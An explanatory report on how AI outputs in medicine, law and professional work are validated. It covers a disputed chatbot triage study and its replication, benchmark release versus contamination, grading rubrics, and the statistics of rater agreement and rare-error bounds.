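Format had the opposite effect in their first study, which used 17 scenarios of their own. Five models scored 6.4 points higher when they could answer a natural message freely. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it answered in prose. In an earlier version of the paper, they therefore blamed format, "not model capability". After the second study, they changed this to "not only model capability" and withdrew the general claim that natural conversation restores performance. They could make this correction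 partly because Ramaswamy and colleagues had released cases that someone else had written.

The replication used the plain version of each case, without any false reassurance or barrier to care. The released data include ChatGPT Health's answers to those versions, in which it under-triaged one of the four emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider this result, rather than the 52%, the right comparison for their 17%. It is the closer match, but one response per case is too few for a good estimate. For example, ChatGPT Health triaged the plain version of the asthma case with measurements correctly but under-triaged 13 of that case's 16 variants.

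### The disputed label

The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, so the headline result depends on whether D is the only acceptable answer for him. He is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using his inhaler four times, but he can still speak in full sentences. In the version with measurements, his blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised and he breathes out at only about 62% of his best rate. Ramaswamy and colleagues read this as impending respiratory failure, cite two asthma guidelines, and write that no experienced clinician would delay.

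The physician who audited the replication did not share their label. If the label had allowed either C or D, as it did for 12 other scenarios, all 28 of those responses would have counted as correct. The diabetic patient would then have been the only clear emergency left, with an error rate of 16%.

The D label is harder to defend for the version without measurements. That version omits the carbon dioxide and breathing figures but keeps the label, so the chatbot was never given the signs of respiratory failure cited to justify it. A cautious physician might still send the man to hospital, but would need other grounds.

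In a small audit, a physician who co-authored the replication reviewed a sample that the team had deliberately weighted towards hard cases. On the 15 contested answers, the physician's own view of the right level of care fell within the benchmark's accepted range less than half the time. The physician also rated the models' advice as safe in 20 of 23 sampled answers. One physician's opinion of a few difficult cases can't overturn the judgement of three others who agreed closely and worked from guidelines. But it does make "the chatbot missed an emergency" a less certain description of those 28 responses than "the chatbot disagreed with the study's physicians".

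### What the original authors can still say

Fraile Navarro and colleagues sent their cases directly to six general-purpose models, not to ChatGPT Health, which adds its own instructions and settings. The Mount Sinai team's log recorded a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model that was not among the six. The replication therefore can't rule out that a weaker system accounts for part of the gap between 52% and 17%.

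Part of the original finding also recurred. Without measurements, most answers about the asthma patient were below D in all four formats. The product also made errors in its written explanations, not just in its letter answers. In the explanations, which Ramaswamy and colleagues also published, it told the asthma patient that his condition didn't appear immediately life-threatening. A user who read only the explanation might well have stayed at home.

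The original study required single-letter answers because it tested whether race, sex or false reassurance changed the advice, and comparing 960 letters is much easier than comparing 960 paragraphs. The paper acknowledges that a forced choice leaves out the hedged advice a chatbot might otherwise give. It also argues that a system that fails with tidy clinical information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages of real patients. The replication doesn't settle that argument. Patient-style messages scored lower when the models answered in prose, but the grading may explain much of the drop, and the rewrites left nothing out, so they didn't test incomplete messages.

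The replication does not test one of the study's most serious findings, because that finding concerns a feature of the product rather than the underlying model. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although the clinical risk was the same.

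OpenAI's objection is also unresolved, because neither team let a conversation continue past the first answer. In the replication, 60% of the free-text answers advised seeking more urgent care if a condition was met that the patient still had to check or watch for, and 37% asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a tester can let the model ask questions before scoring its advice. OpenAI could also publish its results for such conversations, but the statements it gave to Medical Economics and Healthcare Brew contained no figures.

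### What to release

Each item in the table below would expose a different kind of error. The last column shows whether publishing it would risk contamination.

| Item | Error it can expose | Does publishing it give away the test? |
|---|---|---|
| System version and test dates | The result describes a different system from the one in use | No |
| Exact prompts | The wording leaves out or distorts something the answer depends on | The template does not, but the cases do |
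| Answer format | The score depends on how the system had to reply | No |
| Reference labels and how the testers set them | The "correct" answer is wrong or disputed | The labels do, but the method does not |
| Raw responses | The scoring misreads what the system wrote | Largely, because responses often repeat the case |
| Denominators for every subgroup | A percentage rests on very few cases | No |
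| Grader instructions | The grader errs in one consistent direction | General instructions do not, but a rubric for each case does |

An outsider needs the exact prompts, because summaries of them can be unreliable. In the main table of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, the asthma patient used his inhaler four times "without relief". In their supplement, he had partial relief. The difference matters to a physician deciding between C and D, and an outsider can tell which description the chatbot received only by reading the prompt.

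Raw responses are useful even to the people who collected them. In a side experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a program to extract each model's recommendation from its answer. An early version couldn't handle answers with text formatting, which made some models appear to send too many patients to emergency care. A reader who had only the final scores would probably have blamed the models for the error.

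An outsider needs the rule for applying the labels as well as the labels themselves. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a later test of chatbots on questions about breathing problems, reports two agreement rates for the same 150 ChatGPT-5.5 answers. The chatbot matched the preferred level of care 77.3% of the time, and either that level or another acceptable one 88.7% of the time. Both figures are legitimate, but a developer who published only the second could seem to have a much better product than a rival who published only the first.

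Grader instructions matter because two graders can follow the same ones and still differ. When the models gave free-text answers to the original prompt for the diabetic patient without measurements, one automated grader classified one of the six answers as D, and the other classified five as D. Averaging the two would have hidden how much the result depended on the grader.

When a study reports denominators, a reader can tell which of its claims are best supported. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the crisis banner appeared inconsistently, and they also concluded that it was inverted, appearing more reliably for patients at lower risk. According to their supplement, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts who had identified a method, and in 23 of 96 responses to those who hadn't. All 23 came from one scenario, so there is very little evidence for the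 inversion, although the inconsistency is well established.

### When publishing spoils the test

Ramaswamy and colleagues put their cases, prompts, responses and analysis code online without restriction. If a later chatbot scores 95% on the 60 cases, nobody will know whether it has become better at triage or learned the answers from the published files.

How much a test loses by being released depends on what it is for. The Mount Sinai team studied how one product behaved in January 2026, and later training can't change that result. A one-off study like this loses little by releasing everything, and the release allowed a second team to test the format and dispute the label. A benchmark that developers will use for years to compare new models could lose much more.

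Such a benchmark can release some of its cases and keep the rest private, as NOHARM, a test of medical advice, does. Outsiders can then judge the quality of the public cases, and a model that does much better on them than on the private ones has probably seen them before. This comparison is weak when the test is small. With 30 cases in each half and scores of around 85%, only a gap of about 18 points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance.

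A developer should release a random selection of cases, because if it chose them itself, it could pick those with the most defensible labels. Even a random half of a small test may leave out the cases that matter. If the Mount Sinai team had released a random 30 of its 60 cases, the chance of leaving out both versions of the asthma case would have been about one in four. Without either version, outsiders could not have disputed the label behind most of the emergency errors.

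A third arrangement is to give the whole set to an independent custodian, such as a university or a public institute, which runs each new model and publishes the scores. This protects the cases better than publication does, and it stops a developer from choosing which results to report. But readers then have to trust the custodian's labels and grading instead of the developer's. The custodian can reduce that problem by letting qualified critics examine the cases if they agree not to copy them, and by publishing old cases after replacing them.

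Custody also has a practical weakness, because testing a model that runs on a developer's computers means sending the developer the questions. The Mount Sinai team entered all 960 prompts through OpenAI's website, so the company's servers received every case weeks before publication. A held-out set remains secret only if the developer agrees not to keep or train on what it receives, or if the custodian can run the model on its own machines. The second option may require access that developers rarely give, especially before release.

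Openness and avoiding contamination conflict less than they first appear to, because several items on the list can be published without revealing any test cases. The Mount Sinai team could have kept every case private and still stated that the 52% came from two conditions, that the chatbot had to answer with a letter, and that three of the paper's authors had set the labels. With those facts, a careful reader could have discounted the headline result, though not rerun the test or discovered that another physician disagreed about the asthma patient. An evaluator who withholds cases to avoid contamination therefore still has no good reason to withhold the denominators.

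### What developers promise and what journals require

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will manage the risk of a catastrophe from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The assessment had four headings, which were identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process, but no separate heading for replication by outsiders.

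A promise that outsiders can replicate a result would have to specify what they will receive and when. Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally avoid such commitments. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and their commitments are often too vague to tell whether the company has kept them. Some commitments also became weaker in later versions without clear justification. Stelling and colleagues accept that vagueness may be practical while the science is uncertain. They also found that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

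California's SB-53 gives these documents some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and violations of vague commitments are hard to establish. The frameworks also concern catastrophes, so a company could keep every commitment in one and still never release the cases behind a claim about triage. A hospital therefore can't rely on them to obtain the files it needs.

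Academic journals ask for more. Before publishing the triage study, Nature Medicine required statements on data and code availability, a standard summary of the methods, and access to the raw data and code for its reviewers. One reviewer reported that the code worked. The study also followed TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 guideline for reporting studies that use large language models. In line with the guideline's items on prompts, the paper prints its templates in full and states that the study used one template throughout and tested no alternatives.

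This disclosure was honest and useful, but the study could satisfy the guideline without anyone checking whether another format would have changed the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend that evaluators of health chatbots run that check by testing the same cases with both free-text and forced answers. They also recommend reporting how often graders disagree, in which direction the errors go, and separate results for cases with and without measurements. These steps would have required extra work from the Mount Sinai team, especially to grade the free text, but the team could have taken them without releasing any cases.

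The rules are looser outside journals. A developer announcing a new model can ignore ISED's guidance on what evaluators should share, the common format for sharing it in Reuel and colleagues' evaluation cards, and NIST's draft of good practice. There is also no reviewer to question the announcement, like the one who asked how many emergencies there were.

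## How do practitioners validate AI outputs?

In the triage test, 28 of the chatbot's 33 errors on emergencies counted as errors only because three physicians had decided that one asthma patient should go straight to hospital. All practitioner validation depends on judgements like this. A careful procedure splits each judgement into smaller decisions, has several people make each decision independently, and records where they disagreed.

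NOHARM, the medical benchmark that keeps most of its cases private, follows such a procedure. It tests how well AI systems answer questions that a primary care physician might put to a specialist, such as whether a cancer patient can continue a drug after a bad reaction to it. It has 100 cases, each with ten variants, and a list of 4,249 possible actions. Twenty-nine physicians gave 12,747 ratings, three per action.

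### Choosing the cases

NOHARM drew its cases from 4,356 electronic consultations from 2023 and 2024 at Stanford Health Care, a US hospital system. In each one, a primary care physician wrote a question about a patient, and a specialist read the patient's records and replied. Three physicians sampled these consultations at random within ten specialties, looking for cases that were clinically significant and detailed enough to answer. They found 149 candidates, then changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values so nobody could identify the patients.

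Specialists from different institutions reviewed each case and its recommended answer. A case entered the test only if all its reviewers approved both, and the team kept ten cases per specialty. In 61% of cases, the reviewers made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing details.

This review removes some of one hospital's habits but makes the cases tidier than the originals. The team acknowledges that the added details may have improved the performance of both AI systems and humans. The cases concern puzzling but mostly non-urgent problems, so a hospital can learn little from a good NOHARM score about how a system would handle emergencies.

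To make the variants, the team had an AI model propose 20 changes to each case, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Specialists picked 10 that would make the case look different without changing the right advice. If a system gives good advice on the original but bad advice on a variant, an irrelevant change has affected its advice.

### Rating the possible actions

The triage test had one or two acceptable letters per case, but a specialist's reply may contain a dozen recommendations, some essential and some optional. NOHARM therefore tried to list everything a system might plausibly suggest. It asked eight AI models for both appropriate and inappropriate recommendations on every case and got 17,278. A physician, with help from two models, merged the duplicates, leaving about 42 options per case. The list has to include inappropriate actions because otherwise the test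 couldn't measure the harm of recommending them. However, if all eight models overlooked an action, it could be missing from the list, and then no system would lose points for omitting it.

Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. The scale combines the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which is used to judge whether an action's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms, with the World Health Organization's classification of harm severity. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that the action is appropriate and that leaving it out could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean that the physician considers the action uncertain. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 mean that the action is inappropriate and that taking it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively.

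The physicians rated actions, not any system's answers, so they could not favour a particular product. They didn't meet to discuss their disagreements, which the team settled with a fixed rule. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise it drops one level. If two of them think that skipping a scan could kill the patient and the third expects only moderate harm, NOHARM records moderate harm. The team chose this rule because severe ratings are noisy, but it means that the published severe-harm rates leave out some errors that most of the raters considered severe.

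### Weighting errors by harm

An invented case shows how the ratings become a score. A 70-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has had black stools for two days, which may mean she is bleeding internally. Her physician asks two AI systems what to do. The table uses NOHARM's weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harms.

| Possible action | Physicians' rating | Weight | System A recommends it | System B recommends it |
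|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send her to the emergency department today | Appropriate | 24 | No | Yes |
| Order a blood count and a clotting test | Appropriate | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Tell her to avoid ibuprofen | Appropriate | 8 | Yes | No |
| Book a follow-up visit | Appropriate | 1 | Yes | No |
| Start iron tablets before any tests | Inappropriate | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Precision is the share of a system's recommendations that are appropriate, by weight. System A's recommendations weigh 18 in total, of which 17 are appropriate, so its precision is 94%. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the system recommended, again by weight. The appropriate actions weigh 41, so A's recall is 17/41, or 41%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

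F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. System A has an F1 of 58%. System B has a precision of 32/33 and a recall of 32/41, so its F1 is 86%.

A recommended three of the four appropriate actions and one inappropriate one, so its F1 without the weights would have been 75%, compared with 57% for B. Unweighted scoring would therefore have ranked A higher, even though A failed to send a bleeding woman to hospital.

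NOHARM's actual scoring adds a few refinements, such as half credit for naming the right drug with the wrong dose. The team chose harm weights of 1, 8 and 24 because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of the systems. Nobody had established that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A hospital that cares mainly about severe errors should look at the severe-harm rate, which the team reports separately.

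### What NOHARM found

The team tested 20 general AI models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

A physician who does nothing omits every appropriate action, so under the scoring rule this baseline fails in exactly the cases where at least one omission counts as severe, which must be about 37 of the 100. The worst system had the potential for severe harm in about two-thirds as many cases as this baseline. But giving no advice is a realistic alternative only for patients who can't get a specialist's opinion in time.

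Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, which is a strong argument for listing and rating the actions in advance. A physician checking an AI system's answer for mistakes will probably notice a dangerous drug, but may overlook a missing test because nothing in the answer points to it.

Some of the omissions may be artefacts of the scoring. The automated grader that matched each answer to the list often scored an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a system or a human physician might not have treated as part of the question. The team warns against reading the harm rates as rates of real injuries. Physicians usually add their own judgement to a system's answers, which the team studied in a separate randomised trial.

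NOHARM also checked whether any system had learned the answers. In June 2026 it published 30% of the cases and kept 70% private. To see how cheating would affect scores, it then gave one model the public cases and their answers in its prompt, and trained another on the public cases until it had memorised them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated systems showed that pattern. This is better evidence than comparing public and private scores alone, because the two test models show that the check can catch heavy cheating. The check might still miss a model that had seen only a few of the cases.

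### Scoring with rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench uses a rubric for each conversation instead of a list of rated actions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations, some synthetic and some from people who were trying to expose a model's weaknesses. The rubrics have 48,562 criteria in total, about ten per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, so an answer can gain points for doing something useful and lose them for doing something harmful.

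Rubrics can cover qualities that a list of medical actions leaves out. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* mentions that HealthBench assesses qualities such as communication and awareness of context. A rubric for the woman on warfarin could give points for asking how much blood she has lost, or for explaining the danger without frightening her. But points are interchangeable, so an answer that omits the trip to hospital can make up the lost points with clear language and sensible advice about ibuprofen, unless the physicians give the trip enough points to outweigh everything else.

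HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a version of HealthBench for clinicians' work. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Physicians wrote the conversations. At launch, OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0 and physicians' own answers scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians who wrote those answers had unlimited time and web access, so haste doesn't explain their lower score. Their answers may have been worse, but the rubrics may also reward details that a physician would normally leave unsaid, and the two totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

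OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI adjusted both for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Neither score is the share of answers that were safe, since a system could reach 63.4% by giving mediocre answers throughout, or by giving excellent answers to most questions and dangerous ones to the rest.

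### Comparing AI with professionals

Another way to validate an output is to compare it with a professional's work and judge which is better. GDPval, also from OpenAI, does this for 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished product. Every task went through at least three human reviews.

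OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used them for its main results. Other experts in the same occupation read the request, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained their ranking. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

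The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but left the writing unchanged, so graders could sometimes guess the source. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, for example, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. An expert who disliked AI, or was impressed by it, could have let that affect the ranking.

A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to classify the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to human work. Most often, the experts considered the output acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3% of the losses as catastrophic, meaning that using the output would have been harmful or dangerously wrong, as with a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic failures made up no more than about 2% of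 all its outputs. That rate may be tolerable for slide decks but would be alarming for advice about medicines. GPT-5.5 has a much higher win rate, but a hospital would need the same breakdown of its losses to know whether catastrophic errors had also become rarer.

The Remote Labor Index instead measures whether a client would accept an AI agent's work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, collected 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, mostly for pay. The projects include architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

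Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, first considered a detailed rubric for each project. They found that work could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they asked evaluators for an overall judgement with written reasons. Unlike GDPval's graders, these evaluators knew which piece was the human's. Some were subject experts and others were trained workers, so the Index is only partly practitioner validation as defined here.

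In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects, or about six. Eight months later, the top score was 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, which would be about 99 projects. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%.

Grading has probably become harder as the agents have improved. In 2025, nearly 18% of the agents' deliverables contained corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, faults an evaluator can spot quickly. Evaluators had at most 20 minutes per project, and might well miss a subtle error in a floor plan when checking several days' work in that time. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often as AI work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time.

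The standard of a reasonable client also works better in some fields than in others. A client can see that an animation is eight seconds long instead of eight minutes, but a patient usually can't see that a physician left out a test. In medicine, then, someone with specialist knowledge has to decide what is acceptable.

Both tests leave out much of what professionals do. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

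### When lawyers grade legal answers

Legal answers are hard to validate because two competent lawyers can defend different ones. University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford study in which 16 American law professors wrote 40 questions like those students ask in contract law courses. The professors also wrote answers, then compared answers from colleagues and AI models without knowing which was which. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*.

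The professors also flagged answers that might mislead or harm a student. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* gives the rates as 3.5% for AI answers and 12% for the professors' own. These flags are at least as useful as the preferences, because a professor may prefer an answer for being longer or better organised but has to find something wrong with it to call it misleading. The human rate also provides a baseline, without which a reader might think 3.5% was high.

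Law professors answer students' questions as part of their job, so they are practitioners when that is the task being tested. They are less obviously qualified to judge advice to a client who is about to sign a contract. The best answer for a student explains both sides of an argument, but a client may need to know which side a particular court is likely to take. A law firm would need its own test, graded by its own lawyers.

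Scoring different qualities separately would also help. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) describes a legal research test that did this. AI tools averaged 80% for accuracy and lawyers 71%. For authoritativeness, specialist legal tools scored 76%, ChatGPT 70% and lawyers 68%, so a firm that cared most about authoritativeness would have had more reason to choose a specialist tool than the overall scores suggested.

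### Who designed the tests and who paid

OpenAI designed HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and GDPval, paid GDPval's experts, and sells models that the three tests rank. A competitor's model came first when OpenAI published GDPval, which is some evidence that it didn't rig the results. But OpenAI uses its health evaluations to guide ChatGPT's development, so its models may improve faster on those tests than in clinics.

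OpenAI produced the September HealthBench Professional scores by running its own models and Anthropic's, then grading the answers with its GPT-5.4 model. Physicians wrote the conversations, but this is still a first-party evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. An outsider could make it more credible by rerunning it with another grader or by having independent physicians score a random sample of the answers.

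NOHARM is more independent of the AI companies. Stanford, US government health agencies and foundations provided most of its funding, and the funders had no role in the study. Three authors reported consulting or visiting research roles at Google or Google DeepMind, whose models were in the test, and the automated grader ran on Google's Gemini. To guard against favouritism, the team also tried other companies' models as graders. OpenAI's models still ranked highest when Claude and Gemini were the graders.

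The Remote Labor Index doesn't belong to any of the companies whose models it ranks, though Scale AI does business with AI developers. Freelancers supplied most of its projects for $15 to $200 each. Anthropic published the latest score, and its product page doesn't name the people who graded the work. Academics designed the comparison in the Stanford study, and the graders were judging AI that competed with their own teaching, which would, if anything, have biased them against it.

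### How many outputs must practitioners review?

Physicians who review a chatbot's answers, like hospitals that use it, can miss a rare error because it happens not to appear in the answers they see. If each answer independently has probability p of containing a severe error, the chance that n answers contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

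After 100 answers without a severe error, the true rate could be as high as 3%. If a hospital used the chatbot 50,000 times a year, a 3% rate would mean 1,500 severe errors. After 3,000 answers without a severe error, the upper bound falls to 0.1%, or 50 severe errors a year. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, physicians would have to review 30,000 answers and find no severe errors. One severe error in n answers raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, which is 0.16% for 3,000 answers.

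These numbers apply only if the reviewed answers resemble those the chatbot will give in real use. The bound can also be much higher for the patients most at risk. If ten of the hospital test's 100 descriptions were emergencies, a chatbot that got all 100 right would have an upper bound of 3% overall. For the ten emergencies alone, the exact calculation gives a bound of 26%, so the chatbot could still be missing about one emergency in four.

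Answers also have to be independent, and many large tests contain fewer independent answers than their totals suggest. NOHARM has 1,100 items, with 11 versions of each case, and a system that fails on one version tends to fail on the others. The team measured this correlation at between 0.5 and 0.85, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that all versions of a case succeed or fail together. The standard adjustment divides 1,100 by 1 + 10 × the correlation, which makes the test equivalent to between 116 and 183 independent cases. The Stanford study's 3,000 comparisons came from only 40 questions, so they also provide less assurance than 3,000 independent comparisons would.

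Reviewing thousands of outputs is slow and expensive. GDPval's experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work for the first time, and Patwardhan and colleagues valued that time at $86. At that rate, 3,000 reviews would take about 5,450 hours and cost $258,000, with one expert per output. Short chatbot answers would take less time, but using three physicians per answer would triple the work, and the developer might replace the model before the physicians finished.

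Evaluators can limit the number of reviews they need by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose that one patient in ten has an emergency and that the chatbot can cause severe harm only in emergencies. If physicians review 300 emergencies and find no severe errors, the severe error rate is at most about 1% among emergencies and about 0.1% among all patients. They would need to review 3,000 randomly chosen patients to establish the same overall bound. This approach depends on knowing in advance which patients are in danger, so the physicians should still review a random sample of the others, in case the chatbot harms someone whose complaint looked minor.

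## How far do practitioners agree, and can automated graders stand in for them?

A physician who reviews 3,000 answers for severe errors may disagree with a colleague about what counts as one. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that when several physicians judged the same point in OpenAI's medical test, they disagreed 22.5% of the time. Judging whether that rate is high requires knowing how often they would have disagreed by chance.

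### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two physicians each pass 77% of a chatbot's answers but choose them at random. One would pass an answer that the other failed 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time, so they would agree on 64.6% of the answers without reading any. Cohen's kappa measures how much better than this real raters do:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

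If the physicians split on 22.5% of answers, they agree on 77.5%, and kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. A kappa of 0.36 means these two physicians split only about 36% less often than chance predicts.

Both percentages come from HealthBench, but the example simplifies its data. The cases have two to five raters each (94% have two), and the physicians differ in the share of answers they pass. Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters and to scales with more than two points. Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.67 as too low to support conclusions.

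Kappa can be low when almost every answer passes, even if raters rarely disagree. If two physicians each call 97% of answers safe and agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.14, because they would agree on 94.2% by chance alone. Safety ratings are often this lopsided, so a reader needs the raw agreement and each rater's pass rate as well as kappa.

*"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Lausanne University Hospital in which two clinicians rated discharge notes that six small AI models had rewritten for patients. The clinicians' raw agreement on safety was moderate, but their chance-corrected agreement was low or even negative for several models. Xu and colleagues attribute this to lopsided ratings. However, they used Gwet's AC1, which is designed to be less sensitive to lopsided ratings than kappa is, so the clinicians may really have disagreed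 about what was safe.

### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgements by 186 physicians. In each one, a physician decided whether a chatbot's answer met one of 34 criteria. They used a statistical model to divide the variation in these yes-or-no labels by source. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation and differences between criteria for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained.

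The 2.4% means that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a developer can't resolve the disagreement by excluding harsh graders. Rewriting the criteria may not help much either. The criterion has some influence on whether an answer passes but explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

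The unexplained 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in whether answers meet a criterion, because the model had no term for the individual answer. With two raters per case, a kappa of 0.36 implies that about 36% of the variation is between cases and 64% is between physicians judging the same case. Subtracting the criterion's share from the first figure and the physician's share from the second leaves roughly 20% for real differences between answers and 62% for unexplained disagreement.

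Some of that 62% may come from how an individual physician reacted to a particular answer, and some from fatigue or inattention. HealthBench's data can't separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

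In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer. Missing context or ambiguous wording therefore multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while medical ambiguity had no detectable effect.

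Physicians seem able to agree on whether a chatbot has handled an open medical question well, but seem to find it harder when they have to guess what the patient left out. The disputed asthma case in the Mount Sinai triage test may be an example, since one version omitted the measurements that the researchers cited as the reason to send the patient to hospital.

### What to do about a split

The tags for missing context explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but filling the gaps could still cut disagreement across the tagged cases from about 19% to 13%, or by almost a third. This estimate assumes that missing context causes the extra disagreement in conversations that lack it. The reduction could be smaller, because those conversations may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

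Using only complete cases also has a drawback, because real patients leave things out and the test can't show whether a chatbot notices what is missing. An evaluator can keep some incomplete cases and specify in the rubric how a good answer should handle the missing information, such as by asking how long the patient's chest has felt tight.

Adding raters helps with random error. If a single rater has reliability r and raters err independently, the average of k raters has a reliability of

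kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between individual physicians' ratings is r = 0.36, the reliability of their average rating is 0.63 with three physicians, 0.74 with five and about 0.80 with seven. A third physician also breaks ties, which would help in HealthBench, where most splits are one against one. But adding raters only improves the estimate of the average opinion, which sometimes matches no individual physician's view.

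Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found that psychiatrists agreed little when rating AI answers about mental health. Three psychiatrists practised rating together for 90 minutes, then separately rated 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation coefficient, the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicide, and least about answers on ADHD.

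The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of an AI. The strictest gave 92% of the answers a 2, and explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The most lenient thought it was enough to suggest professional help without claiming to offer therapy. Of the answers the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strictest gave 96% a 2. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which misrepresents both psychiatrists' judgments.

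Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve disagreements of this kind, which seems too pessimistic for this example. The two psychiatrists would probably agree on whether an answer contains the reminder. They would still disagree about whether it should, but that is a policy question that a hospital can decide openly. HealthBench uses narrow yes-or-no questions, which may be one reason individual physicians' standards mattered so little there, although three psychiatrists are too few for a firm comparison.

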